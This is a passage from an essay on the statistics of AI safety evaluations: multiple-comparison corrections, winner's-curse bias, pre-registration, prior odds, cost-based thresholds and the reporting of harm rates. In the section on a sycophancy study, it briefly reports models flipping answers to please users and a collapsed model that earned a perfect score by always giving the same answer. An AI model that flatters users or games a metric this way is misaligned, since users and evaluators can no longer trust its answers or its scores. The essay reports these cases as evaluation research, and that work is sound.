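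Picking the best prompt also exaggerates the size of its effect. The largest of five random draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.16 on average. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the best of five prompts that have no effect will show a drop of about 2.5 points on average, more than half of the drop in the example. Low power can exaggerate a published effect even when only one variant is tested, and picking the best of several exaggerates it further.

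### When all the variants share a baseline

These figures assume that each prompt has its own baseline. Most evaluators collect the unmitigated responses only once and compare every variant with them. Half of the noise in each drop then comes from the same 400 baseline labels, so the five results have a correlation of about 0.5 with one another. With this correlation, the 23% falls to 18%, the 16% to 13% and the 2.5 points to 1.7.

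| Useless variants tested | Chance that at least one reaches p = 0.05, separate baselines | Average drop shown by the best, separate baselines | Average drop shown by the best, shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 23% | 2.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 64% | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |

A shared baseline causes a different problem. If the model happened to comply unusually often when the evaluator measured the baseline, every variant will look like an improvement. Five useless prompts will all appear to reduce harm about one time in six, because the baseline only has to be the worst of six equivalent sets of responses. With separate baselines, this would happen one time in 32, so finding that all five prompts reduced harm is weaker evidence when they share a baseline.

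Comparisons between models overlap in a similar way. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, which gives six pairs to compare. If the six tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be 26%. Across 2,000 simulated evaluations, the rate was lower, at 19%, because the pairs share models.

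### Where variants come from

System prompts are easy to count. Many other choices also give chance more opportunities, and the write-up may not mention them.

| What can vary | How it can produce a favorable result |
|---|---|
| Version of the mitigation | The developer rewrites the prompt until the harm rate falls |
| Model | The mitigation lowers harm on one of six models, and the headline is about that one |
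| Harm category | The overall rate doesn't change, but the rate for fraud does |
| Judge | The evaluator tries several judges and keeps the one that shows a drop |
| Temperature | The evaluator tries several sampling settings and reports the best |
| Stopping point | The evaluator checks the p-value as labels arrive and stops when it is low enough |
| Analysis | The evaluator decides which responses to exclude, or which test to use, after seeing the labels |

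Some of these choices add more risk than others. Different versions of McNemar's test give similar answers on the same labels, so choosing among them adds few false alarms. Stopping early adds more false alarms. An evaluator who tests a useless mitigation after every 100 requests, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 13% chance of finding one by request 400.

The problem can also arise when the evaluator runs only one test. An evaluator who notices that the fraud results improved, and tests only those, would have tested the weapons results instead if those had improved. The p-value for fraud doesn't account for that choice.

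### What the corrections control

A family is a set of tests whose errors an evaluator limits jointly. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in the family. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below 5% by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, each needs p ≤ 0.01, so the p-value of 0.034 would not pass.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. This helps someone who wants to report several effects, but the best variant still faces the same 0.01 threshold as under Bonferroni.

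Romano–Wolf also limits the familywise error rate, but uses the data to account for correlation between tests. The evaluator repeatedly resamples the prompts, keeping each prompt's results for all variants together, and shifts the results so that no variant has an effect on average. The best variant's corrected p-value is the share of resamples in which the largest test statistic is at least as large as the one observed for that variant. The evaluator then sets the best variant aside and repeats this for the rest. For five prompts with a shared baseline, the corrected p-value would be about 0.13, versus 0.17 under Bonferroni. Arawjo recommends this method for correlated tests, but only with at least 30 prompts, because it is unstable with fewer.

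The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the results that the evaluator declares significant. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and declares the k results with the smallest p-values significant.

Suppose an evaluator tests one mitigation on five models, and the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.034 and 0.30:

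| Procedure | Thresholds, starting with the smallest p-value | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 for every test | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 0.01 for every test | 1 |
| Holm | 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025, 0.05 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 4 |

Stricter control reduces power. An effect that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time would be detected only 59% of the time at Bonferroni's threshold for five tests. To get back to 80%, the evaluator in the invented example would need about 595 requests instead of 400.

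The number of tests to correct for rises quickly if the evaluator compares every variant with every other. Arawjo gives the example of a grid of eight models and five prompts, whose 40 combinations make 780 pairs. An evaluator who only wants to know which combinations beat one chosen baseline needs to run and correct for only 39 tests.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change conclusions even when the number of comparisons is moderate. Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. When he switched to a mixed-effects model, one of those three narrowly missed the threshold: its p-value was 0.0034, and the limit was 0.0033.

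### A false discovery rate belongs to a set of results

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small models to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to change their answers to please the user. In their main experiment, the share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%. They treat the 166 tests they report across all their experiments as one family, and 77 remained significant after they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%.

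The limit means that, on average, at most about four of the 77 results should be false alarms, but Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't show which ones. The 5% is an average over strong and weak results, so the false positive risk of an individual result can be higher or lower. The cutoff was a one-sided p-value of 0.0228, which corresponds to z = 2.0. Data at the cutoff are at most e^(z²/2), or 7.4, times as probable under a real effect as under no effect. With a 50% prior probability of a real effect, the false positive risk at the cutoff is therefore at least 12%. For a one-sided p-value of 0.0001, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.1%.

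Whether a result passes also depends on the other results tested with it. In the example with five models, p = 0.034 passes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure only because three of the other p-values are smaller. If the other four were all above 0.05, it would have to be 0.01 or lower to pass. An evaluator could exploit this by adding tests of effects already known to be real, which would make it easier for doubtful results to pass.

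Correcting for 166 tests doesn't fix other problems. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each model once, so their tests don't include variation between training runs. One of the significant improvements came from a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer to everything, which earned it a perfect sycophancy score because it never changed its answer under pressure. The team marked this result as a failure. They also chose one saved version of a model by hand, because their selection rule had picked another collapsed one. This was sensible and disclosed, but no correction accounts for such choices.

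### How much winners lose on new data

Corrected p-values don't fix the exaggerated effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the best of several variants overstates its effect, before any filter for significance:

average overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ is the average maximum of a set of standard bell-curve draws, one per variant (1.16 for five variants), e is each variant's own noise, excluding noise from the shared baseline, and s is the standard deviation of the variants' true effects. In the invented example, e is 1.5 points. If the five prompts are equally good, s is zero and the overstatement is 1.7 points. If s is 3 points, the overstatement falls to 0.8 points, because the best-looking prompt is then more likely to be one of the best. Subtracting 1.7 points from every winner would therefore often be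 too much.

Hu and Tang studied models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test set. They also tested the results on 600 separate questions not used for selection. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

Automated prompt optimizers, which generate and test many candidates, had the same problem. The team ran an optimizer called GEPA, starting from an instruction that was already good. On the 16 questions used to choose between candidates, scores rose by 25 points on each of two classification tasks. On the separate questions, the gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. These tests measured accuracy, but a developer who uses such an optimizer to minimize the harm rate on a few dozen requests should expect the same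 kind of error.

Larger test sets and less intensive searches reduce the overstatement but don't remove it. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top models' scores on 14 public leaderboards were overstated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two models tied for first among 173. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

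### The case against correcting

Some tests concern separate questions. If a company tests a fraud filter and a weapons filter, someone who wants only the fraud filter has no reason to care how many tests the weapons team ran. Correcting for multiple comparisons across both sets of tests would make the evidence for the fraud filter look weaker, although neither the filter nor its test has changed.

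The boundaries of a family of tests are also partly arbitrary. Nobody suggests correcting for all the tests a researcher runs in a career. Mytsyk and colleagues corrected across their whole paper because they regard the false discovery rate as a property of everything the paper reports. If they had published each experiment separately, they would have had several smaller families and perhaps a different list of significant results.

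Correcting for multiple tests can also hide harm in safety work. Suppose a developer checks whether an update made a model worse in any of 20 categories. If a single uncorrected test would detect an increase in harmful outputs 80% of the time, a Bonferroni-corrected test would detect it only about 40% of the time. A false alarm might take a few days of extra checking, which is often better than releasing a model that has become more willing to help with weapons. The correction also penalizes developers for checking more categories.

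Hu and Tang found that strict tests can also limit improvement during development. When their loops kept a new instruction only if it passed a McNemar test at the 5% level, two models ended with gains 7 and 12 points smaller on one task than when the loops kept any instruction that scored better. For a developer who has to choose one of five prompts, the one with the best score is usually a reasonable choice.

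These arguments are good reasons not to correct every list of tests, but they don't justify reporting the best of five prompts as if it were the only one tested. The tests belong to one family if a significant result for any of the five prompts could have led the developer to make the same announcement, such as "our system prompt reduces harmful outputs". Correcting for five independent tests raises the p-value to 0.16. The false positive risk then rises from at least 24% to at least 44%, given a 50% prior that at least one prompt works and the bound that assumes symmetric effects. Separate claims about fraud and weapons don't need a joint correction if both are published whatever the results.

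### Choosing the comparison in advance

An evaluator can avoid the correction for multiple comparisons by naming one primary comparison before seeing any results and specifying its variant, model, judge, prompts and test. The evaluator can still report the other comparisons as exploratory. The primary comparison keeps the full 5% threshold, so it loses no power. Without a dated public record of the plan, readers have to take the evaluator's word that the comparison was chosen in advance.

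Some language models consist of many subnetworks, called experts, and run faster if they use fewer of them. *SafeStart* tested whether using fewer experts also makes these models answer more harmful requests. It applied Holm's correction to a main family of 21 tests, from seven models and three ways of presenting the requests. The team fixed this family slightly late, after two of the models had already run, and disclosed this.

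It also reported the results without those two models. In the remaining 15 tests, two increases in harm were still significant, as were decreases on two other models. The largest increase, 18.4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, is not among them, so that model was evidently one of the first two. But about 101 responses on that model became harmful and only 14 became safe, a split that no plausible number of alternative analyses could produce by chance, so the late plan matters much more for the smaller effects.

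Pre-registration also exposes findings that don't hold up. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, self-improvement had seemed to make a model worse at sorting banking questions. They pre-registered that prediction and tested it with new data. Only four of eight runs ended worse than they started, and the average loss was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7.

### Testing the winner on new prompts

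Developers rarely know in advance which prompt will be best, so choosing one primary comparison beforehand won't suit all of them. They can instead choose the winner on one set of requests and measure its effect on another. In the invented example, splitting the 400 requests in half would raise the standard error on each half to 3 points, and a drop of 4.5 points would give a p-value of 0.13. Writing new requests is better than splitting a small set, but they shouldn't be rewordings of the old ones, which would keep some of the chance advantage that helped the winner get chosen.

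The SafeStart team tested its method on 889 new requests after freezing all settings and specifying the analysis. The method runs all the experts for the prompt and the first few words of a response, and fewer afterwards. On one model, the remaining increase in harm was 0.6 points on the original requests and 2.6 on the new ones. On another, it fell from 1.3 to 0.8. A version that protected only the first word or word fragment left an increase of at most 0.9 points on each of three models with the original requests, but about 2.4 points on average with the new ones. Some of these differences may be due to the kinds of requests, since the new ones came from other collections.

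In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate method called SIREN. The developer freezes a shortlist of variants and scores them on requests that the search never used. The software repeatedly splits these requests into two parts, weights the variants by their scores on one part, and calculates the weighted average of their scores on the other. This uses the data more efficiently than a single split. But with the default setting, variants with harm rates between 10% and 15% get nearly equal weights, so the result is close to the shortlist's average. A developer who will deploy only the best variant needs a separate estimate of that variant's harm rate.

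The simplest remedy is to rerun both the winner and the baseline on new requests. Rerunning only the winner isn't enough, because the baseline may have scored badly by chance and made the winner look better. If 18% of the labels again differ between the two, a test with 80% power to detect a drop of 4.5 percentage points needs about 700 new requests. Since the first estimate is probably too high, the developer might plan for a drop of 3 points, which requires about 1,570.

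Smaller checks are still useful. Hu and Tang scored the original and final instructions on 64 new questions, which removed the average bias from the reported gains. Individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points, so a check on 64 requests would reveal a badly exaggerated effect but could not confirm a drop of 4.5 points.

### How common the problem is

Nobody can tell from a published p-value how many variants the developer tried. Developers could show this by publishing a log of every version they tested, with each response's label, the date and the reason for stopping. Researchers could then estimate how much reporting the best variant overstates the improvement by choosing the best variant on half of the requests, measuring it on the other half and repeating this with many random splits. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues used such splits to check their corrections on leaderboards,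 where the top model's score on the selection half was off by an average of 2.4 points. If the overstatement for safety mitigations were usually under half a point, readers could mostly ignore it when a developer claims a 4.5-point drop, but if it were 2 points or more, they should wait for a confirmation run.

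## Which prior odds and error costs to assume

Estimating how likely the 4.5-point drop is to be a false alarm requires assuming a prior probability that the mitigation works, even if the developer tested only one system prompt, on independent requests and with an accurate judge. Under the bound that assumes symmetric effects, the false positive risk is at least 24% if that prior is 50%, and at least 74% if it is 10%. Some critics think the calculation is wrong with either prior, because it gives special weight to an effect of exactly zero.

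### Is an effect ever exactly zero?

Arandjelović (2019), in *A more principled use of the p-value?*, argues that no real treatment has an effect of exactly zero. Colquhoun had written that a true zero is easy to arrange by giving the same pill to both groups. Arandjelović objects that two people can't swallow the same pill, and that any two pills differ slightly in their contents. On this view, researchers should ask how probable it is that the effect is large enough to be useful, rather than whether there is an effect.

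Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of "The reproducibility of research"*, dismisses the point about pills as pedantry, but also gives a better answer: a null hypothesis of "very nearly zero" leads to much the same result. In the invented example, suppose useless mitigations shift the harm rate slightly in either direction, with a standard deviation of half a point. With a 50% prior and the most favorable bell curve for mitigations that work, the false positive risk is 29%, compared with 27% for an effect of exactly zero. The more realistic null hypothesis makes the evidence look slightly weaker, so the objection gives no reason to put more trust in the p-value.

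The approximation fails on very large test sets. With 40,000 requests and the same share of changed labels, p = 0.034 would correspond to a drop of about 0.45 points. The mitigation might well have some effect, but most deployers would consider it too small to matter. In that case Arandjelović is right that it is better to ask how large the effect is.

Arandjelović also claims, mistakenly, that no single hypothesis can have a probability above zero, because infinitely many hypotheses could have produced the data. A prior can put half of its probability on an effect of zero and spread the other half over all the other effects, as Colquhoun's method does. Arandjelović's charge of inconsistency is stronger. Colquhoun calls a lump of probability at zero "entirely reasonable" with little argument, but rejects other priors because nobody will ever know them. In the response, Colquhoun concedes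 that the choice was arbitrary but maintains that it was reasonable.

### How much depends on the lump at zero

The size of the lump of prior probability matters more than whether it is at exactly zero. Colquhoun quotes a 1987 comment by George Casella and Roger Berger, who doubted that most researchers would give the null hypothesis even a 10% prior, since people don't run experiments they expect to fail half the time. Without a lump, the conflict with the p-value mostly disappears. In the invented example, a flat prior gives a 1.7% probability that the mitigation fails to lower the harm rate, which is half the two-sided p-value. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, also argues that the claim that p-values exaggerate the evidence comes from assuming a lump.

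Colquhoun answers that anyone can pick a prior that makes the two numbers agree, and that doing so without evidence for the prior is a parlor trick. That is fair, but the same objection applies to a prior with a 50% lump at zero. Colquhoun partly accepts this, and describes the published false positive risks as both maximums and minimums. They are maximums because a lump at zero is a skeptical assumption, the kind that suits a drug regulator. They are minimums because fewer than half of the effects tested may be real. So the "at least 24%" in the invented example is a minimum only for readers who accept the lump.

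Readers who can't agree on a prior can still use the Bayes factor, which Colquhoun would be happy for researchers to report instead. At p = 0.05, most methods give a Bayes factor of about 3 in favor of a real effect, and it is at most 3.2 in the invented example with symmetric effects.

Even the Bayes factor depends on how much a working mitigation would reduce harmful outputs. Machete objects that the usual formulas treat power as a single number, although it varies with the size of the effect. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, add that the usual figures hold only for two-sided tests of whether the effect is exactly zero. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XV* defends those figures on the grounds that p-values nearly always come from such tests too, which makes the two comparable.

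That defends the comparison, but a deployer still has to decide whether a safety mitigation is as likely to increase harm as to reduce it. If only a reduction is plausible, the Bayes factor in the invented example could be as high as 9.5. Both this and the earlier value are well below the 28 to 1 odds that someone might wrongly infer from p = 0.034. Colquhoun's warning about overstated evidence therefore still holds, but the exact percentages depend on how often mitigations do practically nothing, which we can't determine from an argument about pills.

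### Guessing the prior

Colquhoun's 2014 paper used a 10% prior in one of its main examples. In *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015) thought this was far too low, because science could hardly have succeeded if scientists were wrong 90% of the time. They asked 11 senior colleagues in their physiology department how often experiments had supported their hypotheses. The guesses ranged from 50% to 90% and averaged about 70%. Loiselle and Ramchandra also checked 25 recent papers, mostly in cardiovascular biology, and found that 22 supported the hypothesis.

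Neither survey measures a prior. The colleagues had judged their hypotheses with the same significance tests whose reliability was in question, as Loiselle and Ramchandra acknowledge. The 25 papers also came from journals that prefer positive results. With 80% power, only 80% of the tests would succeed even if every hypothesis were true, so the 88% success rate probably reflects selective publication as well as true hypotheses. If the surveys' figures were right, a significant result would usually be trustworthy. Loiselle and Ramchandra calculate that with 80% power and a prior of 55%, only 5% of significant results are false alarms.

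Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, returned to how to interpret a single result of p = 0.047, for which the false positive risk is at least 26%. That figure assumes a 50% prior, so it doesn't depend on the disputed 10% prior. It also applies to one result with a p-value near the threshold (p-equals), whereas the 5% figure applies to all results below the threshold (p-less-than).

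A developer that asks its own safety team would have the same problem, because the team remembers the mitigations it shipped and judged them on evaluations like the one in question.

### Where a prior for mitigations could come from

Machete considers the prior almost impossible to know, partly because nobody can say which population of hypotheses to count. Lakens and colleagues also ask whether a "base rate" refers to all of science, one discipline or one researcher. A safety team has to choose whether to count all mitigations, all system prompts or all system prompts by the same developer. The prior could differ a lot between these groups, so it means little unless the evaluator says which one it describes.

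Replication records are one source of prior odds. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) suggest that the prior odds of a real effect in psychology experiments may be only about 1 to 10. They base this on replication results and on prediction markets, in which researchers bet on whether findings will hold up. Lakens and colleagues point out that the replication estimate came from a model of just 73 studies, and consider the data insufficient to support a general figure. There seems to be no comparable record for safety mitigations.

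Developers could build one more easily than psychologists can, because a model can answer another 4,000 requests overnight. Suppose a company retested its last 50 system prompts, including those it had rejected, on 4,000 new requests each. If 18% of labels changed, as in the invented example, each retest would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1.9 points. If 25 of the 50 prompts worked, the prior for the next one would be 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 63%. The minimum false positive risk in the invented example would then lie between about 16% and 35%, a much narrower range than 24% to 74%.

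Machete doubts that such records can help, because researchers can identify false positives only by running more significance tests, which can also be wrong. But a retest ten times as large produces far fewer errors, and the company can estimate how many mitigations work without classifying every one correctly. A biased judge is a bigger obstacle, so people would have to label some of the responses.

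### Estimates from published p-values

Researchers can also estimate how many false positives a field produces from its published p-values, without repeating any experiments. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) did this for five medical journals in *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of (Randomized) Clinical Trials in Medical Journals*. They collected 19,751 p-values from the abstracts of 6,056 clinical trials published since 2000, and used only one per abstract so that related results wouldn't count several times.

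The method uses a limit that Branko Sorić described in 1989. Suppose 100 tests give 30 significant results. The number of false alarms is greatest if the tests detected every real effect, because all 70 nonsignificant results must then come from treatments that do nothing. Those 70 are the 95% of useless treatments that raised no false alarm, so the other 5%, or about 3.7 treatments, did raise one. At most 3.7 of the 30 significant results, or 12%, are false. In general,

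maximum share of false alarms = (1 − d)/d × α/(1 − α)

where d is the share of all tests that are significant and α is the threshold.

It is hard to estimate d because journals publish significant results more readily than others. In these abstracts, 69.7% of the results were significant. Schimmack and Bartoš estimated the share before this selection with a method called z-curve, which fits a mixture of bell curves to the significant results alone and calculates how many other results there must have been. If many p-values are only just below 0.05, the tests probably had low power, and many similar tests must have failed and gone unpublished. If most p-values are tiny, few tests are missing. The resulting estimate of d was 30%, with an interval of 20% to 41%.

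The resulting limit is 13% at the 0.05 threshold, with an interval of 8% to 21%, and 4% at the 0.01 threshold. Ioannidis's claim that most published findings are false looks much too pessimistic for these trials. Estimates for individual journals ranged from 7% for *The Lancet* to 29% for *JAMA*, with wide intervals.

The 13% is an upper limit on the average risk, not the risk for any single result, and the calculation counts a treatment with a tiny, useless effect as a success. It also doesn't determine the prior. If 30% of tests are significant, the prior probability of a real effect could be 26% with perfect power, 33% with 80% power, or 56% with 50% power.

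Schimmack and Bartoš warn against generalizing their results to other disciplines, or even to other medical journals. Unlike these trials, few safety evaluations report p-values. Z-curve would also count tiny p-values caused by ignored clusters or a biased judge as strong evidence of real effects. A low estimate of false positive risk for safety papers would therefore be reassuring only if their labels and standard errors were sound.

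### A threshold of 0.005

If nobody knows the prior odds, a field can ask everyone for stronger evidence. Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed lowering the default threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". They calculate that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 2.5 to 3.4, and a p-value of 0.005 to one of 14 to 26. With prior odds of 1 to 10, at least 33% of significant results are false positives at the 0.05 threshold and at least 5% at the 0.005 threshold, whatever the power.

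That 5% is again an average over all significant results. For a p-value of exactly 0.005 and the same prior odds, the group's Bayes factors imply a false positive risk of 28% to 42%. The stricter threshold is an improvement, but a result that barely passes it is still weak evidence if real effects are rare.

Under this proposal, the invented result would only be suggestive. To count as significant, the 72 changed labels would have to split 48 to 24 instead of 45 to 27. To keep 80% power for a drop of 5.9 points, the evaluator would need about 680 requests instead of 400, in line with the 70% increase that Benjamin and colleagues give for common tests. The extra requests add little expense when the evaluator is testing a system prompt with an automated judge, but a lot when each test is an agent task that costs hundreds of dollars.

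Benjamin and colleagues also cite replication rates. In psychology, 50% of original findings with p < 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the rates were 85% and 44%, based on only 16 studies. Lakens and colleagues tested the difference in psychology and got p = 0.015, which counts as only "suggestive" under the proposed standard. They add that some researchers may have adjusted their analyses until p fell just under 0.05, which would also make those findings replicate less often. A stricter threshold would help with that problem too, since *Big little lies* simulated such practices and found that the worst type I error rates fell substantially at 0.005.

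Lakens and colleagues would drop the single threshold and the word "significant". They want researchers to choose a threshold for each study before collecting data, and to justify it by the costs and benefits of each kind of error. That threshold could be above or below 0.05. Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, also want thresholds to fit the context, and object to choosing them so that p-values match Bayesian measures. *Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* rejects both fixed and flexible thresholds and recommends relying on several independent studies.

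Machete finds that a lower significance threshold reduces the share of false alarms, even after allowing for the real effects it misses, but that how much it helps depends heavily on the prior. If 4 in 9 significant results are real, a threshold ten times lower raises that share to 8 in 9, assuming power stays the same. If most significant results are already real, lowering the threshold helps much less.

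The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Benjamin and colleagues agree that the threshold should depend on the prior odds and the relative seriousness of each kind of error, and they present 0.005 as a standard of evidence, not a rule for policy. A common default makes sense for a headline that a mitigation "significantly reduces" harm, because readers can't examine every developer's reasons for choosing a different threshold. But someone deciding whether to deploy the mitigation has to consider the consequences of a mistake.

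### What each mistake costs

A false claim of reduced harm can expose people to harm by leading the developer to release a model because of a mitigation that does nothing, or to remove another safeguard that worked. A missed reduction also exposes people to harm, because the developer discards a safeguard that would have prevented some harmful responses. A stricter threshold is therefore not automatically safer. If a system prompt takes almost no resources to add and all the existing safeguards stay in place, a false claim does little damage. But if the developer releases the model because of the prompt, a false claim could be far worse than a missed reduction.

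Machete shows how to turn these costs into a threshold. The evaluator chooses the threshold that minimizes

expected cost = P(useless) × α × cost of a false claim + P(works) × β × cost of a missed reduction

where α is the type I error rate and β is the probability of missing a real effect. Lowering α raises β, and the best balance depends on the prior and on the ratio of the two costs. The table applies this to the invented example, assuming that a working mitigation lowers the harm rate by 5.9 points. The thresholds are for a one-sided test, on which the invented result has a p-value of 0.017, or 1.7%.

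| Cost of a false claim, compared with a missed reduction | Best threshold, 50% prior | Best threshold, 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 28% | 9% |
| The same | 8% | 1.4% |
| Ten times | 1.3% | 0.13% |

The same result passes in three of the six cases and fails in the other three. None of the six thresholds is close to the conventional one, which is 2.5% on this scale. Machete's own example also gives best thresholds above 7%, a range researchers rarely consider.

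Machete warns that the method is limited because people often can't put numbers on error costs. A safety team may not know whether a false claim is five or fifty times worse than a missed reduction. But it can usually say which is worse, and the table shows that even a rough answer can matter more than which version of a test the team uses.

### How much evidence a deployer needs

Kaur uses error costs and prior odds to make a related decision, whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The two hypotheses are that the risk is elevated, with a harm rate of, say, 1%, and that it is acceptable, with a rate of 0.5%. Let O₀ be the odds of elevated risk before the evaluation, and let the loss ratio L be how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one.

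The deployer should go ahead if the expected loss from deploying is no greater than the expected loss from waiting:

P(elevated | data) × cost of unsafe deployment ≤ P(acceptable | data) × cost of delay

Dividing both sides by P(acceptable | data) and by the cost of unsafe deployment gives

odds of elevated risk after the data ≤ 1/L

Those odds equal O₀ multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ, which is how many times as probable the data are under elevated risk as under acceptable risk. The deployer should therefore go ahead only if

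Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L·O₀)

If an unsafe deployment is 100 times worse than a delay and the prior odds of elevated risk are even, τ is 0.01, so the evaluation has to reduce those odds a hundredfold.

The same reasoning applies to the mitigation if L is instead the cost of a false claim divided by the cost of a missed reduction. The highest acceptable false positive risk is 1/(1 + L). A limit of 5% makes sense when a false claim is 19 times as bad as a missed reduction. With a false positive risk of 24%, the deployer should rely on the mitigation only if a false claim is at most 3.2 times as bad.

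### What a clean sheet is worth

Developers often support a safety claim by reporting that none of the test prompts produced a harmful response. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the harm rate in that case, but the deployer in Kaur's framework needs the likelihood ratio. If p₁ is the elevated rate, p₀ is the acceptable one and the n prompts are independent,

Λ = ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ

Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If none of them produces a harmful response, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 0.1% versus 0.05% is 0.77. Someone who started with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only 44%, because models with either rate usually get through 520 prompts without a harmful response.

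The same result of no harmful outputs is much more informative about common harms. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, which lowers the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 7%. That is still short of the hundredfold reduction, which Kaur calculates would require 915 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is again half of it, the deployer would need 9,204 prompts. For an elevated rate of 0.01%, the deployer would need 92,097.

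The number of clean prompts required also depends on the prior odds. At the 1% rate and with L still at 100, a deployer who initially gave elevated risk a 10% probability would need 478 clean prompts, so AdvBench would be enough, while one who gave it a 90% probability would need 1,351. These numbers assume that the prompts are independent and that only two harm rates are possible. More prompts would be needed if some were paraphrases of others, and a model with a true rate of 0.7% fits neither hypothesis.

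A single harmful response can be evidence that a model's rate of harmful responses is acceptable. If the elevated rate is 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful responses, so seeing just one favors the acceptable rate, with a likelihood ratio (elevated to acceptable) of 0.15. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, one harmful response favors the elevated rate, with a ratio of 1.54.

The most serious harms often combine a high L, which demands strong evidence, with a low harm rate, which means each clean prompt provides very little. Kaur proposes using a more discriminating test instead. Suppose a team of expert attackers would get a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team would reduce the odds of elevated risk ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. Three independent failures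 would be enough for the hundredfold reduction. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five independent failures would provide less evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team.

Those percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a developer would have to have the attackers test models already known to be unsafe and others known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that developers routinely build models with a known dangerous capability for such comparisons, but almost never report how often their tests succeed against those models.

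## What a safety report should state

By the end of an evaluation, the developer has most of the numbers readers need to judge a claimed reduction, but seldom publishes them. Arawjo writes that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. This figure appears to come from a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, who counted papers that used statistical methods to compare models. The review covered many kinds of benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence about safety evaluations.

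Kaur did a preliminary review of safety disclosures in nine public documents about leading models. Only one harm rate came with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. That rate is probably the Claude 2 result of four bad cases in 328 prompts. None of the harm rates came with the information about related prompts that readers would need to interpret them.

Reports on tests of dangerous knowledge were also incomplete. *STREAM* is a list of criteria for reporting such tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with it. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. But Google's report included labeled confidence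 intervals, so a report with a low total can still contain the most useful number.

A safety report should state whether a margin of error is a 95% interval or one standard error. Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% (±0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1. That margin implies about 5,600 independent responses if it is a 95% interval, but only about 1,460 if it is one standard error. Without a label or a sample size, readers can't tell which kind of margin they are seeing.

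A claimed reduction also needs a measurement from before the mitigation. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that most companies reported tests from either before or after they added safety measures, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1, while Google reported only tests of Gemini 1.5 with its safety measures in place. Reporting both may still not provide two harm rates to compare, because tests before mitigation usually measure what a model can do, while later tests measure whether it refuses.

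Afrasyab's study of a prompt for medical questions shows that a single author can report much more. The judge labeled 592 of 1,200 answers unsafe without the prompt and 296 with it, and the labels improved in 348 pairs and got worse in 52. Afrasyab also states which comparison was chosen in advance and discloses abandoning an earlier analysis because the answers under the two prompts were mostly to different questions.

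Readers can use those counts to check how much the main interval of 21.8 to 27.7 points depends on treating the 1,200 pairs as independent. Four models answered the same 300 cases, so their results may be correlated. If the models' results on each case had been perfectly correlated, the interval would widen to about 19 to 31 points, and the drop under that judge would still be far from zero.

### What official guidance asks for

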